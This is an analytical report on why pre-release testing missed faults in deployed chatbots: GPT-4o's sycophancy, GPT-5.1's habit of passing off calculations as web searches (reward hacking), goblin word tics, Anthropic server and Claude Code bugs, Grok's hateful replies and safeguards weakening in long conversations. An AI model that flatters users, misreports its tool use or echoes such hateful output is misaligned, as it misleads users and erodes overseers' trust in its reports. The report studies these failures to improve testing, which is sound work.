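*OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and paying users were due to get it later that day. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that training had embedded the flattery in the model, so new instructions could not easily undo it.

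This case fits unmeasured behaviour better than known and released, since the testers had noticed a sign of the fault without identifying it. One could also argue for untested input. OpenAI admitted that its fixed test sets were not "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy, and said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The test sets may well have contained few requests for such advice. But ChatGPT flattered almost any idea a user put forward, and trial users were free to ask for personal advice. Broader test sets would have helped only if the grader had also checked for flattery.

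### Tests for flattery since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when a trial looks good. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception measurements more to track progress than to stop a launch. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice much difference.

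The published tests since then only partly cover flattery. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, has no section on sycophancy, and OpenAI's report for GPT-5.4 does not list it among the safety tests. The closest tests cover emotional reliance on the model and mental health, and probably would not include praise for a bad business plan. In deliberately difficult mental health conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided disallowed replies 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

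Flattery would not fit neatly into any of the 20 categories in the replay study by Williams and colleagues either. Two of them cover encouraging harmful dependence and reinforcing delusions, but none covers flattery in general, so the study's failure counts largely leave out the fault behind the GPT-4o rollback. OpenAI may run flattery tests that it doesn't publish.

*DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, directly scores several kinds of sycophancy, including affirming the user, attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, and dismissing evidence against them. Higher scores mean more of the behaviour.

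| Model | Affirming the user | Grand significance | Dismissing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 45.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.8 | 38.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.4 does far better than GPT-4o, especially on grand significance. Its score for affirming the user fell less, but the ideal score is above zero because some users deserve affirmation. The GPT-4o in this comparison is presumably not the April version, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than a year earlier. If so, the rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left a good deal of it. The older GPT-4 Turbo scores much lower than GPT-4o, so the problem did not shrink with every new model. The test deals with delusions, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the models flatter people who want help with a cover letter.

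### Calculations disguised as web searches

The second fault, calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model did arithmetic in its browser but suggested that it had looked something up, which is deceptive even though the answer may well be correct.

OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through behaviour that the score was not meant to encourage. Williams and colleagues don't identify the reward that led GPT-5.1 to do this, but if it simply counted uses of the browser, typing in a sum would score as well as a careful search and take less effort. The safety report for GPT-5.4 lists the fault as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which hints at another advantage for the model, since a calculation has no web page to cite.

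In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 models, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour. According to the GPT-5.2 safety report, monitors that read the models' reasoning found deception in 7.7% of production traffic for GPT-5.1 Thinking, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and slightly more than that for GPT-5. These rates combine several kinds of deception, including reward hacking, and the report doesn't give a separate figure for each. Calculator hacking may explain much of the temporary rise, but the published figures can't confirm it.

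Those monitors checked samples from pre-release trials with real users, the same kind of trial in which the flattering GPT-4o had done well. This time OpenAI scored the replies for a particular fault instead of relying on users' opinions of them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had done this before releasing GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's report also includes five tests that were designed to provoke deception. The scores below are rates of deception, so lower is better.

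| Measurement | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Browser tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

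Deception in real traffic fell by almost four-fifths between the two models. It also fell on the prompts modelled on real traffic, but it hardly changed on the broken-browser test and rose on the other three tests. Part of that rise comes from instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave the model no room to say that the image is missing. Even so, anyone who relied on the artificial tests would have thought that GPT-5.2 was the more deceptive model.

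The broken-browser test seems the closest to calculator hacking, but it was unlikely to expose the problem, because every search fails in that test and a model can pass off a calculation as a search only when the browser works. A grader who read only the final reply would also tend to miss the problem, because a correct calculation looks like a correct answer. Catching it requires comparing the reply with what the model did in the browser.

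The replay study's audit would have caught the fault before release using only old GPT-5 conversations, even if GPT-5's original replies did not contain it. The inputs were ordinary, since users were already sending requests that would trigger the fault in the next model. OpenAI says that narrower test sets "may never surface" such behaviour, but does not say whether its own test sets contained suitable requests. The original tests therefore most likely missed the fault because they did not measure the behaviour, though untested inputs may have contributed.

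By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had a name for the fault, a grading prompt and a large supply of recent conversations, and the forecast still went badly wrong:

| | Calculator hacking per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in use | 11.0 |
| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in use | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by more than four-fifths, but the actual rate more than tripled. The simulation's forecast was off by 21-fold, while assuming no change would have been off by 3.2-fold. Chance can't explain the gap, because in roughly 200,000 replayed conversations the forecast corresponds to about three cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

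Most of the error came from the simulator, so the cause here is a changed system. The mistake could also have influenced a release decision. In March 2026, OpenAI cited earlier replay estimates that contained this fault as a sign that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behaviour.

At GPT-5.4's rate, calculator hacking affects about one reply in 2,800. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm. The person most likely to be harmed is someone who trusts a figure because the model appears to have checked it against a source.

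### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a more trivial fault through several models. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the release, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Most uses were in metaphors, and the words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

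The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time an internal analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

This is a rare case in which a developer has published both a group's share of traffic and its share of the failures. The two percentages imply that goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest:

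(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The real concentration was probably even higher, because some mentions are appropriate, such as when someone is planning a fantasy game, and most of those presumably came from users with other settings.

So a small group of inputs can produce most of the failures. But this group was easy to identify, because OpenAI had created it by offering Nerdy as a menu option. Nerdy users might ask about anything from tax to baking. The standing instruction distinguished their conversations from others, so a test set organised by subject would have shown no concentration of failures.

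Testing each personality separately would have required far fewer replies to find the problem. Suppose one ordinary reply in 10,000 mentioned a goblin for no reason, compared with one in 128 with the Nerdy personality. For a 95% chance of seeing such a mention, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary replies but only about 380 Nerdy ones.

OpenAI points out, however, that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. The fault lies in how often the word recurs, so a grader that judges replies one at a time could reasonably pass every one of them. Detecting the fault requires counting the word across many replies and comparing the result with an earlier model's.

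To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies written during training. It checked how each reward signal had scored replies to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. That explains why Nerdy conversations had so many goblins, but goblins were also increasing elsewhere, even though the reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions.

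### How the habit spread

OpenAI tracked both groups during training and found that mentions rose together, by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The company's explanation is that a style learned under one instruction can carry over to others, and that training the model on its own writing then reinforces it. The Nerdy reward favours playful replies, including some that mention goblins. The model writes more of these replies, and some are used to train it further, which makes it still more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

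OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Based on the published percentages, moving those users to the default style would remove about two-thirds of all mentions of the words. GPT-5.4 Thinking did use them less afterward. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, used them more than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy conversations. Removing the small group of conversations where a fault is concentrated doesn't help much once training has spread the fault to the rest.

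The evidence for this spread is good but incomplete. Two rates that rise together might have a common cause, such as a second reward that also favored mentions of creatures. Training one model with the Nerdy reward and an otherwise identical one without it would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study from outside OpenAI, examines the more general question of how trained habits carry over between contexts. It uses a training set of replies that all mention a goblin. In one of them, the reply to a user who asks the time in Perth mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

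If OpenAI's explanation is right, small groups of inputs deserve more testing than their share of failures would suggest. Someone who sampled mentions of goblins from default conversations in early 2026 would have found them in answers on many subjects, with no sign of where the habit began. Testing the Nerdy personality would have shown a stronger form of the fault, perhaps before the weaker form became common. The case for extra testing applies only to faults that training rewards in one setting. If a model gives bad divorce advice in Tagalog because its training data included little legal text in that language, the fault should not spread to its advice in English.

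The cause differed between releases. With GPT-5.1, it was unmeasured behaviour. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI had seen the rise in goblin mentions and judged it minor, which makes that release a mild example of known and released. GPT-5.5 is a clearer example, because employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex. Its training had begun before anyone found the source. OpenAI responded by giving the model a standing instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant.

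The replay study's audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations did not report the goblin references either, though its sample overlaps with the last days of the Nerdy personality and almost certainly contained many of them. The researchers were looking for misalignment, and the goblin references were a fault of style.

### How the three cases compare

| | Flattery | Calculator hacking | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
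| Inputs | Everyday requests, including personal advice | Everyday requests already present in GPT-5 traffic | Any subject, most often with the Nerdy personality |
| Measured before the fault first reached users | No | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| How it came to light | Complaints, within three days | OpenAI's own research | Complaints about tone, then a word count |
| Known harm | Encouragement of delusions and rash decisions, never counted | Misplaced trust, never counted | Mostly annoyance |
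| Main causes | Unmeasured behaviour, known and released | Unmeasured behaviour, then changed system | Unmeasured behaviour, then known and released |

Ordinary requests were enough to trigger all three failures. OpenAI's trial had already collected suitable test inputs for the flattery case, and a sample of recent conversations would have supplied them for the other two. More varied prompts might have exposed calculator hacking sooner, but only if someone had also compared the model's replies with its browser use.

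The evidence is weaker for the more harmful faults. OpenAI can say what share of "goblin" mentions came from one personality, because a computer can count a word. It has published no rate for the most harmful of the three faults, the sycophantic replies in the April update. That model had an audience of about 500 million people a week and was in use for about four days, so even a low rate of dangerous encouragement could have affected many people.

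Three cases from one company can't establish how often failures come from ordinary inputs. OpenAI chose which faults to write about, and it is much more likely to publicly explain a fault that millions of people encounter than one confined to a rare language or an obscure branch of law. The accounts also come from the people who built and tested the models, and outsiders can't see the original test results.

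Training rewards contributed to all three faults, so developers could decide what to measure by examining each new reward before using it. They could take pairs of replies to the same prompt and look for what the higher-scoring ones have in common, as OpenAI did for goblins after the fact. For thumbs ratings, this might have shown that users favour replies that agree with them. Comparing word counts could have picked out "goblin" even if nobody suspected it, but no single word marks flattery, so someone would first have had to think of it and write a prompt to grade replies for it.

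## When the released system differs from the tested one

ChatGPT's flattery, disguised calculations and goblins came from training, which changes the model. A product can also get worse with no new training, because people use a system made up of the model and the software and settings around it. A router sends each request to one of many servers, where software picks each word using probabilities that the model calculates. A setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Other software adds a system prompt that users usually don't see, and determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. A developer can change any of these after testing. A developer's test setup can also differ from the product, as OpenAI found when its simulator badly underestimated calculator hacking.

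### Three server faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access to it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The three bugs behind Claude's poor answers in August and early September 2025 were all in this infrastructure.

The longest-running fault was a routing error. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

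About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. That is compatible with a low rate per request. If each message were routed independently with a 0.8% chance of error, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages tended to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none.

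On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

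The third fault involved a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To avoid nonsense, the server software considers only the most probable next tokens, typically enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and picks one at random. Anthropic was using a fast, approximate method to find these tokens. The approximation should have affected only very unlikely tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. If a model gives "Paris" a 98% chance as the next word and the software drops it, the software has to pick from words that share the remaining 2%.

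Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding the compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

### Why a prompt could pass once and then fail

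These faults made answers vary for reasons unrelated to the prompt or the model's usual randomness. With the routing error, the answer depended on which server received the request. The compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests a server processes together), so a person's answer could depend on how many other people's requests the server was handling at that moment.

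The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. An engineer who reran a user's failed prompt could easily get a good answer and conclude that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups of users. It later said that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations", meaning tests whose scores vary a good deal by chance. A simple calculation shows how much noise can hide. Suppose a correctly routed request succeeds 70% of the time and a misrouted one 50% of the time. (Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers really were.)

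| Share of requests misrouted | Fall in the average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 percentage points |
| 16% | 3.2 percentage points |
| 100% | 20 percentage points |

On a test of 1,000 tasks, chance moves the score by up to about three points either way. A developer would need to run more than a million tasks before and after the change to have a good chance of detecting the 0.16-point fall. But about 90 tasks on each type of server would be enough to detect the 20-point difference between them. The test tasks could be ordinary, as long as the developer compared results by server.

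Besides noise and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, Anthropic faced privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the symptoms differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the complaints with that day's load-balancing change.

All three faults fit the "changed system" category. The corrupted output was probably also an "unmeasured behaviour", because Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process only afterwards. In its early weeks, the routing error also fits "too few samples", because a test of the live service would have included few misrouted requests.

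### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The faults Anthropic described in April 2026 were in the software that connects Claude to a programmer's files and tools. Anthropic made three changes between 4 March and 16 April, and each got past testing for a different reason.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, which the company judged a good trade. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium, either because it suited them or because people rarely change a default. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the default to high.

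The cause here is publicly known. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, writes in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* that Anthropic's evaluations and internal use failed to catch any of the three issues. That is too harsh about the issue with reasoning effort, because the tests had found the decline but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind it.

The change on 26 March affected how Claude Code handles Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back with each new message, so that Claude has a record of why it made a particular edit. Anthropic caches recently used text to make the next request cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so resuming a long session after a break is expensive. Anthropic decided that when a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code would drop the old reasoning once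 and then carry on as usual. Because of a bug, it instead dropped the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of automated test and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. To see the bug, a tester had to leave a session idle for an hour and then send more than one message, because dropping the old reasoning on the first message was intended. Even then, the tester might have missed it, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, including when staff tested the version that outsiders used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

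Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the company's account and had recently closed dozens more. He estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. He is one unusually heavy user, but programmers normally leave sessions idle over lunch or overnight. Anthropic could measure how common this is from message timestamps, but it gives no figure in its account.

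Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so on 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations Anthropic chose. The company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop when the instruction was in place. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

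The account is consistent with two explanations. The first evaluations may have lacked the kind of task that the instruction harmed, which would make this an untested input. Or they may have included too few such tasks to detect the drop. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, a developer would need about 3,700 tasks in each of two separate runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, though fewer if the same tasks ran with and without the instruction. A drop on one evaluation out of many can also be due to chance, but that is less likely here because both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the drop.

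Some users had measured the decline themselves. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Her audit can't separate the effects of the three changes, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. But she measured how Claude worked as well as what it produced, and a change in how it worked could appear in logs before it lowered scores on tests of finished tasks.

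### Grok's hidden instructions

In 2025, new instructions twice caused much more visible failures in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People on the social network X can ask Grok a question by typing "@grok" in a post.

In mid-May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* cites a question about why business software is hard to replace, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

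xAI did not say whether anyone had tested the new prompt. Since Grok brought up South Africa in nearly every thread, as VentureBeat describes it, a handful of questions on any subject would probably have exposed the problem. No gap in the range of test inputs is needed to explain this failure.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave users advice on breaking into a man's house and assaulting him. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which unexpectedly brought back a set of discarded instructions. After experimenting with the wording, xAI blamed three lines that told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Grok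 therefore joined in when a thread was already hateful, although Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting.

*Groks instructies*, a copy of xAI's full statement, explains that the company usually tests a new model by itself first. It then connects the model to the bot on X and tests the whole system, including how its instructions work with the range of personas found on X. These tests take place before a new model goes live. xAI does not say whether the 7 July update, which changed the code around the model, went through the same checks. If it did not, the failure came from a change to the system. If it did and passed, the tests either lacked hateful threads or missed the fault in Grok's replies to them.

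In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked what testing had preceded the May and July updates, whether it had shown any signs of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had gone ahead. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, answered a similar letter from another group of lawmakers. Jewish Insider obtained her reply, in which she called the failure "a bug, plain and simple" and said that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update. She added that the model itself had not changed and that other services using it were unaffected. Jewish Insider's article mentions no test results. xAI also published no safety report when it released Grok 4 in July (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

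A deliberate change to the instructions may also have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that line on the evening of 8 July (Saeedy, 2025, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*), presumably because someone there suspected it was contributing. The timing fits xAI's explanation better, because the public line had been in place since 6 July and the worst posts began only after the later update. The two sets of instructions may also have worsened each other's effects, and xAI has not published the experiments that could settle this.

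A system that searches the web can change without its developer touching it, because other people can change the pages it reads at any time. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web because it didn't have one, and found a viral meme about it calling itself MechaHitler. The same question would probably have been harmless in a June test, before the meme existed.

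### Whether an idle session is part of the input

If an input is only the text that a user types, an idle session is not an input, and neither is a server route. A broader definition also includes the state of the user's session, such as its length and any breaks. The broadest includes everything that affects the reply, down to the server and the hidden instructions. The choice decides how these eight faults divide between untested input and changed system:

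| Fault | Text only | Text and session | Everything that affects the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's wrong servers, corrupted output and compiler bug | Changed system | Changed system | Untested input |
| Grok's instructions in May and July | Changed system | Changed system | Untested input |
| Claude Code's memory loss after an idle hour | Changed system | Untested input | Untested input |
| Claude Code's brevity instruction | Untested input or too few samples | Untested input or too few samples | Untested input or too few samples |
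| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | Known and released | Known and released | Known and released |

Excluding the brevity instruction, untested inputs account for none of the faults under the narrowest definition, one under the middle definition and six under the broadest. The table assumes that xAI had not tested Grok with the new instructions. The broadest definition makes "untested input" nearly meaningless, because it counts any fault that appears only under untested conditions, even if the developer had repeatedly tested the user's exact words.

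The middle definition is the most useful because it separates what users do from what the developer does. A programmer could have avoided the memory fault by starting a new session after lunch, but rewording a request would not have kept it from going to the wrong server. The separation is imperfect, because a business could have avoided nearly all the misrouting by buying access to Claude through Google, though few people would call the choice of supplier part of a prompt.

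The remedies differ as well. A developer can catch the memory fault by adding a test in which a session sits idle and then continues for several turns. To catch the routing error, the developer should run existing prompts on every type of server that users reach, since writing more varied prompts would be wasted effort. The memory fault needed some of both remedies, because the display change could have hidden it even from a tester who left a session idle.

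### What the companies promised, and what happened next

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguished working servers from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. When complaints about Claude Code arrived in 2026, the company could immediately confirm that its servers and direct access to the model were unaffected, a modest sign that the server checks had improved. But neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the new faults at first. Tests that bypassed Claude Code would have missed all three of the new faults.

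In April 2026, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to use a more gradual release for changes that might make Claude less capable. It also ran its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused the memory fault. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single check on code already known to be faulty, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer reports bugs in sound code.

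InfoQ reports that one user claimed the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had withdrawn the word limits. The user objected to the wording "short and concise", which differs from the withdrawn line, so both accounts may be true.

OpenAI had already moved its staff to the public version of its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025 while investigating similar complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. The team also found a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints.

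OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. Programs that Codex started could lose some of the user's settings. Fitch, an outside developer, traced the problem to a Codex version released on 1 October 2025 and reported it in January 2026, more than two months after the investigation. The fault occurred only in the released build, only on computers set up in certain ways, and gave no obvious error message. Using the public version helps staff find such a fault only if some of them have a setup that triggers it.

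xAI's promises after the May incident had little visible effect in July. It had begun to publish Grok's prompts, tightened the review of prompt changes and announced a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an incident in February on an unauthorised change, so the review needed tightening. But the July instructions came in through a software update rather than an edit to the prompt. They stayed active for 16 hours, and xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 in the afternoon, though its staff had noticed the bad replies that morning.

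After the July failure, xAI replayed the posts and threads that had triggered it to check that the corrected system no longer responded the same way. It also announced more monitoring and further checks before release. Replaying those threads tests whether the same failure recurs, but a new instruction could cause a different one, as the May change did with questions about baseball.

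## Long conversations and long agent runs

Tests that always begin with a fresh session could not expose Claude Code's memory fault, and short tests can miss faults in the same way. Many safety tests consist of one message and one reply, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours, and an agent may work on one task for days. A test set can cover every subject users bring up and still miss failures that begin at the fortieth message.

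### Bing Chat in long sessions

Developers have known about this problem since at least February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of the preview, reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies in a tone Microsoft had not intended. The company suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes adopted the user's tone.

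Microsoft thought the wrong tone took a lot of prompting to produce, so "most of you won't run into it". But it noted that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which it had not fully envisioned, and that a few sessions had lasted two hours. The post doesn't describe the tests before the preview. If Microsoft expected people to ask a few questions and leave, its testers probably ran few two-hour sessions, which would make such long conversations an untested input.

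Microsoft soon limited each conversation to six turns and said it intended to raise the limit. The cap kept conversations to lengths that short tests can cover, but it also cut off conversations that were going well.

### People in crisis

Two and a half years later, OpenAI described a similar pattern in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges", and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but break its own rules many messages later. Separately, the classifier that should block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI gave no failure rate for either problem.

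In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many people might be affected and gives results for an updated version of GPT-5. The table uses its figures. A failure is a reply that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines, and the falls in test failures are calculated from the published scores.

| Area | Weekly users showing possible signs | Test failures, previous GPT-5 | Test failures, updated GPT-5 | Fall in test failures | Fall in failures in real use |
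|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

These percentages of users are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October rates still held, about 1.35 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that these rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

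Until that October, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. The previous GPT-5 failed two to three times as often in the two areas missing from those tests as in suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the test conversations to provoke failures, so the three sets may differ in difficulty, but the pattern is consistent with developers mostly fixing what they measure. For delusions, the lack of standard tests is therefore at least as likely a cause of failure as conversation length.

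The experts who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the failures are disputable.

OpenAI also built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score above 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the second figure must come from a harder test or a different starting point. Without the underlying scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the safeguards still fail late in a conversation.

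### What the lawsuits allege about testing

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, have sued OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely by asking it single harmful questions with no follow-up. They cite the model's perfect score on self-harm instructions in a test of this kind and its 73.5% in a later test that used multi-turn conversations. They also allege that people normally use ChatGPT in multi-turn conversations, so the safeguards broke down in ordinary use.

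Both scores appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report for two models that anyone can download. The older test gives one score for two kinds of self-harm conversation, and the newer test scores them separately.

| Model | Older test | Newer test, self-harm intent | Newer test, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
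| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

OpenAI describes the newer conversations as "highly multi-turn" and more like real traffic, but also as more challenging, so the drop from 100% to 73.5% doesn't isolate the effect of length. It does show that a model can score perfectly on the older test and still fail often on harder conversations about the same subject. The lawyers also infer how OpenAI tested GPT-4o from its report on GPT-5, which came out more than a year after GPT-4o's release and may not cover all the testing OpenAI did at the time.

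OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It argued in court that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, but it does not discuss the test scores. The Decoder reports that the family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

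The count of 100 referrals and the claim that safeguards weaken over time could both be accurate, because a model may direct someone to help many times and still give an unsafe reply later. OpenAI described this pattern in August 2025. Neither the count nor the claim shows what caused the death.

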